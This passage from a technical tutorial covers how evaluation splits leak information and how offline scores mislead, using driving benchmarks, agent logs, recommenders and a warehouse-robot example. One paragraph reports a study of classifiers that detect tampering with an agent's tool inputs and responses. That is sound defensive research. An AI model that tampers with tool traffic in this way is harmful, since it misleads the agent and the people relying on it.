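Poh and colleagues then removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser and tested them on the original benchmark's recorded scenes. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv2, the two sensor-based models lost more, 19.4 and 15.9 points.

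The two designs differ in at least three ways:

- *Scenes.* The NAVSIMv2 score that Löwens and colleagues used combines recorded scenes with artificial ones, which a computer renders from positions away from the recorded path. A memorised path may be less useful from a position that no training drive occupied. Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes.
- *Models.* Löwens and colleagues tested DrivoR, which lost the least of the three models with sensors in the comparison on shared scenes. It still lost 9.1 points there at the Pittsburgh places that training drives had passed, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.
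- *Traffic.* Other vehicles react to the car in the full NAVSIMv2 test. In the tests by Poh and colleagues, they replay their recorded movements.

Nobody has yet run the same model through both designs, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether memorised places raise scores on rendered scenes. Their evidence for recorded scenes is strong because they compare models on identical scenes, include a model that can't recognise places, and find the loss where memorisation would cause it.

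The Pittsburgh result of Löwens and colleagues is harder to interpret. There is no obvious reason why removing Pittsburgh from training would improve driving there, so the 3.7-point rise suggests that chance can move the score by several points. NAVSIMv2 has only 174 scenes from Pittsburgh, from 19 drives. A test this small could miss a modest benefit from memorisation, although it would be unlikely to miss an 11-point loss.

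The Bench2Drive result may have a different explanation. In their main experiment, Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, which included the road layout but nothing about current traffic. The model's score on the original NAVSIM fell only from 93.7 to 91.1, but the share of Bench2Drive routes it completed successfully fell from 30.5% to 9.5%. Knowing the place therefore helps much less on Bench2Drive than on NAVSIM, so memorised places may add little to the Bench2Drive score, just as the leak added little in the two-room navigation task.

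### Many runs of one task

Developers often run language-model agents several times on each task, for instance to compare models. Suppose each task has five runs and each run independently has a 20% chance of going into the test set. For any test run, the probability that the other four runs of its task are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Almost every test run therefore shares its task with a run in the training set, even though no episode is split between the two sets.

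In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how information shared between episodes affects classifiers that detect attacks in records of agents' tool calls. In an attacked session, someone has tampered with what the agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns, or both. The main dataset has 4,402 sessions from 80 tasks, or about 55 per task.

Zavrak reports the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

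| Information given to the classifier | AUROC, sessions divided at random | AUROC, tasks kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a number computed from the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of the arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With the first kind of information, the classifier misorders about 10% of pairs under the random split and 36% on new tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can learn what an attack on each task looks like without learning to recognise attacks in general. A team that would rather not store the text of users' messages might accept an AUROC of 0.898 under the random split, then find that its detector is only slightly better than guessing on new tasks.

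Splitting the data by task doesn't remove every shortcut. The harmless sessions in this dataset come from eight language models, but the attacks target only one, so a classifier might do well partly by recognising that model's habits. Little described this kind of confound, and splitting by task would not reveal it. The test set also contains only about 16 tasks, so the lower figures are fairly uncertain, even though Zavrak averaged them over three random splits.

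In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) tried to predict whether an agent's run would fail. The simplest model used four counts, such as the number of steps and tool calls. Zhao then added measures of how much a run's later steps rely on its earlier ones, and recorded the change in AUROC. On runs of SWE-agent, which fixes software faults, the added measures raised AUROC by 0.085 when runs of the same task could appear in both the training and test sets. They lowered it by 0.011 when Zhao kept each task's runs together. On tau-bench, where agents look up and change database records, the same change in splitting reduced the gain from 0.046 to 0.028.

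The uncertainty also depends on the unit. The improvement on tau-bench was consistently positive when Zhao repeated the random division with different seeds. But when Zhao resampled whole tasks, the 95% interval ran from −0.005 to 0.100, so the improvement could be due to which tasks were in the dataset. The bootstrap from the previous section therefore needs to draw whole tasks if the results are meant to apply to new tasks.

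Even separate datasets can overlap in this way. Zhao also trained on five datasets and tested on a sixth, comparing the real record of which steps depend on which with a scrambled version. Where the real record had its largest lead, it fell behind the scrambled version once Zhao also withheld the test dataset's family of tasks from training.

Both studies test classifiers that read agents' records, not the agents' own policies. They show that a model can exploit similarities between runs of the same task, but not how much a random split would inflate the score of an agent trained on such runs. That inflation could be larger or smaller than these figures.

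In *When History Lies*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained policies to read a conversation that contains misleading earlier messages and decide whether to answer the user or call a tool. Each recorded conversation can supply several of these decisions, taken at different points. These decisions share a customer, a booking and much of the text. To keep them together, the researchers assigned each source conversation to training, validation or test before creating any examples from it. Every example, including the versions with misleading messages added, took the assignment of its source.

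They also set aside 600 examples in which the correct action is to call one of six tools that were never the correct choice in training. The results suggest that their training method generalizes less well to new tools than to new conversations. It raised the smaller model's share of fully correct tool calls from 58% to 91% on new conversations with familiar tools, but only from 62% to 74% on the six held-out tools.

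The untrained model did no worse on the held-out tools than on the others, so their difficulty probably doesn't explain the smaller gain. Much of what the model learned seems to apply mainly to the tools it practised on. The 74% figure is therefore more relevant to a developer who expects to add tools after release. All the examples come from airline and retail customer service, so neither figure is strong evidence of how an agent would perform in a different setting, such as a hospital.

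Artificially generated episodes can share information in less obvious ways, for example by reusing an invented customer or company. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) measured "world-identity leakage" in its own generated records.

### Information from later dates

A split by place, person or task can still let a model train on events that happened after the test episode, which gives it information that a policy never has in use.

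One example comes from research on recommender systems, which choose the films or products to show each user. Suppose Ann rated her last film in 2015, Ben was rating films from 2010 to 2019, and Cara joined in 2018. Ben's taste matches both Ann's and Cara's. A model trained on everyone's ratings can connect Ann to Cara through Ben, and then recommend a 2018 film to Ann for a test date in 2015.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, found that all four models they tested recommended items that didn't yet exist at the time of the test. Keeping all of a user's ratings together doesn't prevent this, because the training set still contains other users' later ratings. Of the common splits they compared, only a single cut-off date for all users prevents it. Adding more future data changed accuracy unpredictably, sometimes raising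 it and sometimes lowering it, and changed which model ranked first, so developers can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount.

Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, describe how to split data by date when an episode may span the cut-off. The training set contains only events before the cut-off, and the test set contains only episodes that began after it. If an episode spans the cut-off, its early part stays in training and the rest goes unused.

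One study accepts a random split if users' preferences are long-term and mostly static. To check this, the study counted how often shoppers moved between two products in a combination nobody had made before. Such new combinations remained fairly common day after day. On two shopping datasets, splitting by date left less overlap between the combinations in the test and training sets than holding out the last event of each episode. On a third dataset, which covers only 18 days, the two splits gave similar results. Splitting by date therefore matters less for a short log, in which little has time to change.

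Dates also matter outside recommendation. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines of code in 120 software projects and trained models to predict how soon each line would disappear. An early classifier scored an implausibly high 0.92 on a measure like AUROC. Gurov traced this to the split, which had put lines from the same *commit* (a set of changes saved together) on both sides.

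Files kept whole can still share information, because a project that drops a feature usually deletes code from many files at once. Gurov measured *concordance*, the share of pairs of lines that a model ranks in the correct order of survival, for which guessing gives 0.5. For lines removed with their file or in a large edit, and comparing only lines within the same project, concordance was 0.71 with a split by file. Gurov's corrected figure is 0.61.

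In the strictest test, Gurov trained a model on lines written before a certain date and tested it on lines written in the following six months. Concordance was 0.11 lower than with the split by file for large removals, but only 0.05 to 0.06 lower for small local edits. A large removal depends on decisions about a whole feature or project, which many lines share, whereas a small edit presumably depends more on the line itself.

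A lower score on later data may partly reflect changes in the world after the cut-off, as well as the removal of leakage. A forecast of how the policy will do next month should include both effects, but one test period is only a single sample of the future. If the last 200 warehouse episodes fall in the weeks before Christmas, the test will measure how the robot performs in crowded aisles. Gurov reduced this problem by repeating the test with five different cut-off dates.

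### When the policy returns to known places

A stricter split isn't always more accurate, because many policies will be used in places or with people from their training data, like the previous section's device that tracks one patient's recovery. A taxi company may operate only on streets where it has already recorded thousands of drives. The 4 to 7 points that DiffusionDrive, Latent TransFuser and DrivoR gained at visited places would be a real benefit to that company, and a test on new streets would understate how well its cars drive.

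Lilja and colleagues say that using a known map is a legitimate task, and object only to reporting the result as the ability to map an unknown road. Löwens and colleagues cite several systems that deliberately store information from earlier drives to improve mapping or planning. The objection is correct, but acting on it safely requires some care.

In one scene, Poh and colleagues found that models trained on the original training set left out drivable ground that the cameras could see, because the map labels for that place also left it out. A model that relies on memorized labels could make mistakes when a known place changes, for example after roadworks. Tests recorded in the same weeks as the training data will rarely include such changes. A company that returns to known places should keep those places in the training data but test on later dates.

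Most policies also meet a mixture of the familiar and the new. If a share p of episodes takes place in known surroundings, the expected success rate is

p × (success rate in known surroundings) + (1 − p) × (success rate in new surroundings).

Suppose the warehouse robot completes 98% of deliveries in familiar aisles and 90% in aisles that staff have rearranged. If one delivery in ten goes through rearranged aisles, the overall rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 90% = 97.2%. If half of the deliveries do, it is 94%. The engineers can make this calculation only if they measure the two rates separately. A random split would give them a single rate for an unknown mix of familiar and rearranged aisles.

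A stricter split can underestimate performance even in new places, because holding out a large region or many tasks leaves less varied data for training. Engineers often retrain the policy on all the data after testing, and the final version may do a little better than the test suggested. This effect doesn't explain the NAVSIM losses, since the two training sets were almost the same size (85,109 and 83,945 scenes), but it could be considerable when a log covers only a few buildings or users.

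### Choosing the split unit

The rule that follows is to hold out whatever will be new in use, and to let training and test share whatever will be familiar. In practice:

1. List what the episodes have in common, such as places, people, tasks, tools, dates and the program that generated them.
2. For each item, decide whether the policy will meet new examples of it in use, and roughly how often.
3. Hold out whole examples of everything that will be new. If use will include both new and known examples, test each case separately.
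4. Measure the remaining overlap, for example as the share of test scenes within 5 metres of a training scene.
5. If the effect of the overlap is in doubt, train the policy with and without the related data and compare both versions on the same test cases. A simple model that can't recognise the shared feature, like Ego-MLP, helps separate memorisation from other differences.

The table applies the rule to the warehouse robot.

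| Planned use | What will be new | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| The same building over the next few months | The date | All episodes after a chosen date |
| The same building with a new storage area | The area and the date | Every visit to certain areas, and all later episodes |
| Other buildings | The building | All episodes from certain buildings |
| New kinds of delivery | The task | All episodes of certain kinds of delivery |

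Each run of an agent belongs to one task, so splitting by task keeps runs whole. But a drive can pass through several regions. When a nuScenes recording crossed the border between a training region and a test region, Poh and colleagues cut it in two. This separates the places but leaves parts of one recording on opposite sides of the split, with the same weather and perhaps the same vehicle ahead. Dropping the training part would avoid that but waste data, and the loss could be large for the warehouse robot, which may cross half the building in one delivery.

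How much the test setting differs from the training setting also matters. Lilja and colleagues provide one set of splits for new neighbourhoods in known cities and another for new cities, which they consider harder. Results for a new city depend heavily on the city chosen, so they recommend rotating the cities between training and test and averaging the scores.

Splitting by a larger unit also leaves fewer independent observations. If the engineers had logs from ten buildings and held out two, they would have only two observations of how the robot performs in a new building, even if each building supplied thousands of episodes. The log in the example comes from a single building, so no split of it can estimate performance in another, and the engineers would have to collect data from other buildings.

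## What logs can show about a policy that would act differently

Every episode in the warehouse log records what happened after the old controller's choices. If the new policy would turn into an aisle that the old controller always avoided, no split will put that aisle into the test set. The engineers can still score the new policy's proposed actions on the recorded states, or try to estimate what would have happened if the new policy had been in control. Both work well when the two policies act alike and get worse as the policies diverge.

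### How small errors accumulate

The quadratic bound from the first section, which allowed up to 40 wrong actions per warehouse episode, comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). As before, ε is the error rate on states from the log, and H is the number of steps. Here the log records the expert that the policy copies. Suppose each step has a loss between 0 and 1.

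A short argument gives the bound. Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the expert would be, so the probability that it makes any mistake is at most H × ε. After that mistake, the worst possible result is a cost of 1 at every step, or H in total. The expected extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

H × ε × H = H²ε.

Some policies come close to this limit. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. A similar case in a warehouse would be a robot that should always stay in the right-hand lane of a two-lane aisle. Suppose the new policy has learned to stay in whichever lane it is in, but drifts into the other lane once in 1,000 steps. On recorded states, which are all in the correct lane, it makes an average of 0.2 errors per 200-step episode. When it drives, it stays in the wrong lane after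 a drift until it drifts back, and it spends an average of 17.7 steps per episode there.

This happens because the policy doesn't correct its mistakes. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that takes recovery into account. It uses the error rate on states that the new policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The expected extra cost is then at most

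u × H × ε.

If the expert can undo any wrong turn with 5 extra steps, the bound for the warehouse robot is 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 1. But nobody can undo a collision with a forklift, so if a wrong action can cause one, u may be as high as 200, and the bound is 40 again. So even an error rate measured on the policy's own states can't rule out serious harm. The engineers also need to know how often the errors happen in dangerous states.

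Both bounds require the true error rate, which may be higher than the rate on the training data.

Ross and colleagues addressed this by collecting different data. In their algorithm, DAgger, the policy drives, an expert labels each state the policy reaches with the correct action, and the policy trains again on the old and new data together. The equivalent for testing is a closed-loop test, which records episodes with the new policy driving.

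### How well open-loop scores predict driving

The bounds describe what could happen, so researchers have also measured how closely open-loop scores track driving performance. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that a model's prediction error on recorded data didn't necessarily correlate with how well it drove, and that two models with the same error could drive very differently. Choosing the validation data and error measure more carefully improved the correlation significantly.

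Newer open-loop measures seem to predict closed-loop driving better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight models on both NAVSIM (open-loop) and Bench2Drive (closed-loop). The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two benchmarks put 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order. An older measure, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving across seven models.

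The eight models differ widely in quality, with driving scores from 46 to 89, which makes many of the pairs easy to order. All three disagreements are among the five models with the highest NAVSIM scores:

| Model | NAVSIM score | Progress part of NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
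| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |

SafeDrive has the best collision score of all eight models in NAVSIM, but VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt both beat it in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises as slow driving. Their own data fit this explanation poorly, because SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than either VADv2 or Hydra-NeXt. The version of Bench2Drive's rules used for this comparison also reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score. Accumulated errors or the reactions of other cars may be responsible, but eight published scores aren't enough to tell. Repeated runs of one model can differ by about 5 points, so the order of DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 could be partly due to chance.

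Developers more often need to know whether an update is better than the version already in use. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this with PlanTF, a model that plans a car's path from the positions of surrounding objects. In each of 12 runs, they retrained it on seven groups of recorded driving in turn, varying the training method, the order of the groups and the random seed between runs. They then scored the final version from each run in two ways. The open-loop score was the average distance between the planned and recorded paths at 5,120 recorded moments. For the closed-loop scores, the model drove through 20-second scenarios in a simulator.

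The final version scored better than the original on the open-loop measure in 6 of the 12 runs, but worse on all four closed-loop measures in all 12. A team that released every update that improved the open-loop score would therefore have released six that probably drove worse. In one run, the average distance from the recorded path over eight seconds shrank by 1.5 metres while the main closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

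Taken alone, that fall could be due to chance, and the 12 runs aren't independent, since they share an original model and a set of scenarios. But Li and colleagues also ran eight final versions (four of PlanTF and four of a second model, Diffusion Planner) through a larger set of 630 scenarios, and every one scored below its original.

Open-loop scores still ranked the 12 PlanTF runs similarly to the closed-loop scores (rank correlation 0.77) and flagged all four runs in which retraining had badly damaged Diffusion Planner. When Li and colleagues left out those four, the rank correlation for Diffusion Planner dropped from 0.78 to 0.29. They recommend using open-loop tests to detect severe damage and closed-loop tests to decide on a release, which seems right given these results.

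Wang and colleagues cite a study by Waymo, the self-driving car company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as one family of models received more data and computing power. This relationship did not hold between families. The PlanTF results suggest that open-loop scores can be unreliable even for versions of one design, at least when developers retrain a model on one kind of driving after another.

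Some differences between policies can't appear in an open-loop test. *WorkIng* (2026) compared two driving models in simulated highway roadworks. Their overall closed-loop scores differed by only 0.02, but one drove more aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions. An open-loop test replays recorded data, so the recording determines how far the car gets, and the test can't show a trade-off between progress and safety.

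### Estimating results from another policy's log

*Off-policy evaluation* uses a different policy's log to estimate how well a new policy would do. An open-loop test evaluates only the actions the new policy proposes, whereas off-policy evaluation also uses the recorded outcomes. It gives more weight to episodes the new policy would likely have produced.

The weight follows from the formula for the probability of an episode in the first section. Write π for the new policy and b for the behaviour policy. The probability of the same recorded episode under each is

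new: d₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

old: d₀(s₀) × b(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × b(a₁ | s₁) × …

Dividing the first by the second cancels d₀ and every T, which leaves the episode's weight:

w = π(a₀ | s₀)/b(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁) × …

with one ratio for each step. The engineers therefore don't need to know how the warehouse responds to the robot's actions. If G is 1 for an episode that ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from n episodes is

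(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n.

This is correct on average. An episode appears in the log with its old probability, and multiplying by w turns that into its new probability. (A similar weight, based on how likely each test condition is, corrects for tests in which engineers deliberately choose the conditions.)

The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions, each with probability 1/2, and the new policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state. The ratio for a step is 1 ÷ (1/2) = 2 if the recorded action matches the new policy's choice and 0 if it doesn't, and a single 0 makes the weight of the whole episode 0. After 10 steps, on average only 1 episode in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 still matches, and its weight is 1,024.

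A log of 1,000 such episodes has a 38% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimated failure rate is 0%. If exactly one episode matches and it ended in a collision, the estimate is 1,024/1,000, or 102%.

The method becomes useful when the two policies are similar. The table gives the share of episodes that match a deterministic new policy throughout.

| Chance at each step that the behaviour policy takes the new policy's action | Matching after 10 steps | Matching after 200 steps |
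|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 90% | 35% | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 90% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

For 200-step warehouse episodes, then, the log can support an estimate for a slightly adjusted controller but can hardly support one for a new design. Estimation is easier when episodes have few decisions. If the robot makes only three route choices in a delivery and a fixed program does the rest, only three of the ratios in the weight can differ from 1.

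Researchers have several ways to reduce the variance, each with a drawback:

- *Weighting each reward separately.* The reward at step 10 can't depend on later actions, so its weight needs only the ratios up to that step. This helps little with collisions near the end of an episode.
- *Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n.* The estimated failure rate then stays between 0% and 100%, but it is no longer correct on average. If only one episode matches, the estimate is simply that episode's outcome.
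- *Fitting a model of the return.* *Fitted Q-evaluation* trains a model to predict the return from a state and an action, assuming that the new policy chooses every later action. This avoids long products of ratios, but the result depends on the model being right where data are scarce.

*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, 2026) shows that multiplying even two ratios noticeably increases variance. The method fits a *value function*, which predicts the return from each state. A state's value should equal the next reward plus the slightly discounted value of the following state. The method can check this equality one step ahead, which takes one ratio, or two steps ahead, which takes a product of two. On a simulated robot that opens a door, moving from one step to two reduced the squared bias from 0.046 to 0.038 but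 raised the variance from 0.038 to 0.046. An equal mixture of the one-step and two-step checks gave the smallest total error, though only by about 2%.

All these weights require the behaviour policy's probabilities. A software controller can record them as it runs, but evaluators have to estimate them for a log of physicians' decisions. If a physician reacted to something that isn't in the record, such as how ill the patient looked, the estimated probabilities will be wrong and so will the weights.

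### Actions missing from the log

Off-policy evaluation also assumes *overlap*, which means that in every state, the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. If the behaviour policy never takes one of those actions in a given state, the log contains no evidence about what the action would lead to there. Overlap is most likely to be missing in dangerous states, where people and controllers tend to follow the same cautious routine every time.

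Suppose the old controller always brakes for a crossing forklift and policy A from the first section always swerves. The two act identically in all other states. Policy A collides in 50% of episodes that include a crossing and in 0.01% of the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.51% if crossings occur in 1% of episodes.

Policy A would never brake at a crossing, so the ten recorded crossing episodes all have weight 0, and the other 990 have weight 1. The failure rate estimated from the log is therefore about 0.01% on average, a fiftieth of the true value. The software gives no warning, because the log contains only actions that the old controller took, so no ratio involves division by zero. With full overlap, the weights should average about 1, but checking this would not reveal the problem, because the average here is 0.99.

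The log supports a range for policy A's failure rate, from about 0.01% if it never collided at crossings to about 1.01% if it always did. Recording 100,000 more episodes with the same controller would measure the frequency of crossings more precisely but would not narrow this range, because none of the new episodes would contain a swerve. A fitted model would produce a single estimate for swerving, but only by extrapolating from other states or actions, and no data in the log could confirm it.

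When a choice is harmless, such as which of two free aisles to take, engineers can create overlap by having the controller choose at random and record the probabilities. Swerving at random in front of forklifts would be too dangerous, so evidence about swerving has to come from a simulator or a test track.

### Separate episodes for separate jobs

Before the final test, a team may use recorded episodes to train the policies, fit an evaluation model such as fitted Q-evaluation, and choose among the policies. If the team uses the same episodes for more than one of these steps, chance results from one carry over into the next.

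Suppose a policy makes a single decision between two actions that each have a 50% chance of success, and the log contains ten attempts at each. A policy trained on this log will choose whichever action succeeded more often in it. That action's recorded success rate will be 59% on average, but the policy will succeed only 50% of the time in use. An evaluation model fitted to the same 20 attempts will also predict about 59%, so it will appear to confirm the policy's choice. Fitting the evaluation model to new attempts removes this bias.

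The luck in a winner's score (see the first section) grows with the number of candidates. If 540 equally good policies have estimates with independent errors, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point, the highest estimate will be about 3 points too high on average.

For the warehouse log, the engineers might use 500 episodes for training, 150 for the evaluation model, 150 for choosing a policy and 200 for the final test. Each group must again contain only whole episodes.

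Biswas and colleagues apply this separation within the evaluation itself. Their method fits a value function and builds a *critic*, which weights states to expose places where the value function is inconsistent. They build the critic by predicting features of the states that follow each state. Chance events could affect both the critic and the value function if they shared episodes, so each whole episode is used for only one of them. The episodes are split 18 and 17 in the smaller simulations, and 43 and 42 in the robot tasks.

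Their method evaluates a given policy and doesn't cover training or choosing policies. A team that trained its own candidates would have to reserve additional episodes for training and choosing among them. The method's estimates had lower error than those from fitted Q-evaluation in five of six environments, but that comparison tests the whole method and doesn't isolate the benefit of the split.

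The robot logs were also unusually favourable. At each step, the behaviour policy had a 20% or 40% chance, depending on the task, of drawing its action from the policy under evaluation, so no true ratio could exceed 5. The ratios for a log from an old warehouse controller may have no such limit.

### Repeated splits for small logs

Dividing 1,000 episodes into four groups leaves little data for each job, and many logs are smaller. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, studied how much the choice of policy then depends on which episodes happen to land in which group. They compared training recipes, each consisting of a learning algorithm and its settings. Their procedure has four steps:

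1. Divide the episodes at random into two halves, one for training and one for validation.
2. Train a policy with every recipe on the first half and estimate its value on the second by off-policy evaluation.
3. Repeat with new random halves, five times in all, and average each recipe's estimates.
4. Take the recipe with the highest average and train it again on all the episodes.

They tested the procedure on eight datasets from simulators of sepsis treatment, school tutoring and robot control, with up to 540 recipes. The simulators let them run the chosen policies and measure their true returns. The table compares the procedure with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the log into five parts and uses each once for validation. Higher returns are better.

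| Task | Episodes | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | 200 | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Sepsis treatment, partly hidden state | 1,000 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Robot transport | 200 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

A single random split did worst in the detailed comparison on 1,000 sepsis patients. Over 500 repetitions, it picked good and bad recipes almost equally often. Cross-validation also did badly, probably because each validation part holds only a fifth of the episodes. Off-policy evaluation needs many validation episodes because few of them resemble what the new policy would do.

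A single split is risky when informative episodes are rare. If only three episodes in a log show a successful treatment, there is about a 25% chance that a random division puts all three in the same half. Then either the training half has no examples from which to learn the treatment, or the validation half has none for checking whether a policy learned it. Nie and colleagues prove that for some decision problems a single split has a substantial chance of choosing a worse recipe, but that the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1 as results are averaged over more splits. In the sepsis simulator, repeated splits helped less as the log grew but still helped with 5,000 patients.

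Repeated splits make better use of a log's episodes, but they can't supply actions the log lacks. The procedure keeps training and validation episodes separate only within each split. When it uses fitted Q-evaluation, it fits the evaluation model on the same validation episodes it uses for scoring. The final policy trains on every episode, so none remain for estimating its value, a limitation that Nie and colleagues acknowledge. The warehouse engineers could set aside 200 episodes before they start, but if the final policy matched the old controller's action 99% of the time at each step, it would match only about 27 of those episodes from start to finish.

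## Test sets with extra dangerous states

A random test set of 200 warehouse episodes misses all ten of the log's forklift crossings if every one of them lands among the other 800 episodes. The probability of this is

800/1000 × 799/999 × … × 791/991 ≈ 0.11.

A stratified split guarantees only two forklift crossings in the test set, which is too few to show that a policy is safe. A policy that hits half of the forklifts it meets would avoid both a quarter of the time.

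### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the policy completes all n test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

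p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. For 200 episodes, it gives the 1.5% quoted in the first section (the exact value is 1.49%). One collision in the 200 episodes would raise the limit to about 2.4%.

The limit applies to the test's whole mix of situations. If only two of the 200 episodes contain a crossing, the policy could collide in up to 78% of crossings and still have a 5% chance of passing both. (The approximation fails for such small n, so this figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − √0.05.)

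The rule also implies that a test needs 3/p episodes without a failure to show that the failure rate is below p. To show that a policy collides in fewer than 5% of crossings, the engineers need 60 crossings without a collision. If one in a hundred ordinary episodes includes a crossing, they need about 6,000 ordinary episodes to get 60 crossings.

### How many miles a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, did this calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. For some goals and outcomes, they estimated hundreds of billions of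 miles. They concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before release.

At the time, Paddock said the most miles any developer had logged was about 1.3 million, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec. Fleets have since driven much further. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, and its reported total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. That total had grown by about 51 million in three months, so it probably passed 275 million in early July.

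The test that Kalra and Paddock described requires 275 million miles without a death, all driven by the same policy. A company that updates its software along the way is testing a series of policies. The 1.09 figure also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's own comparisons with human drivers exclude freeways.

More frequent outcomes provide evidence much sooner. Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. Human drivers had 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injured or killed someone, and Waymo's cars had 0.01. Waymo's cars had 55 fewer of these crashes than expected, which implies about 3 instead of 58. By the rule of three, 14 million miles without such a crash would have been enough to show a rate below 0.21 per million miles. The crash figures are Waymo's own, although they draw on crash reports that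 the US regulator publishes.

Few teams can run a fleet of this size before deciding whether a policy is safe enough to release. They can instead use a *skewed test set*, in which some situations are deliberately more frequent than in deployment. With 100 crossings, a policy that fails in 20% of them will have about 20 collisions and one that fails in 5% will have about five, a difference that is usually large enough to tell the policies apart. Engineers can build such a set by selecting rare episodes from a log, starting the policy in a dangerous state, or constructing scenarios from scratch.

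### Selecting rare episodes from a log

The warehouse engineers could search a year of recordings for every episode in which a forklift came within five metres of the robot. They must leave out training episodes and any episode in the same split unit as one. The resulting test measures how the policy handles real crossings with real forklift drivers. But the old controller chose the robot's speed and position at each crossing, so the engineers still have to recreate the scenes in a simulator to run a closed-loop test.

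The selection rule can also favour some policies over others. Suppose two policies each fail 10% of scenarios, independently of each other. If engineers build the test from the first policy's failures, the first policy will fail every test scenario and the second will fail 10%, even though neither is better.

A widely used driving test has this problem. The nuPlan benchmark simulates scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving and scores the driving in each from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and similar criteria. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) made two test sets from 14 types of scenario. Test14-random contains 20 random scenarios of each type. For Test14-hard, they ran PDM-Closed, a leading planner based on hand-written rules, on 100 scenarios of each type and kept the 20 with the lowest scores.

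*CarPLAN* (2026) reports the following scores for tests in which the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. CarPLAN, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner are learned planners, tested here with rule-based corrections to their output.

| Planner | Test14-random | Test14-hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 94.8 | 78.9 | 15.9 |
| CarPLAN | 94.6 | 82.2 | 12.4 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.0 | 86.0 | 8.0 |
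| PLUTO | 92.2 | 80.1 | 12.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 90.2 | 66.0 | 24.2 |

The human drives also lose 8 points, so the hard scenes seem to be harder for everyone. Hard scenes can also widen the gap between two planners or reverse their order. CarPLAN leads PDM-Closed by only 2.2 points on Val14, nuPlan's usual set of about 1,100 ordinary scenarios, but by 16.2 on Test14-hard. Among the learned planners, PLUTO is 2.6 points behind Diffusion Planner on the random set and 1.2 ahead on the hard one.

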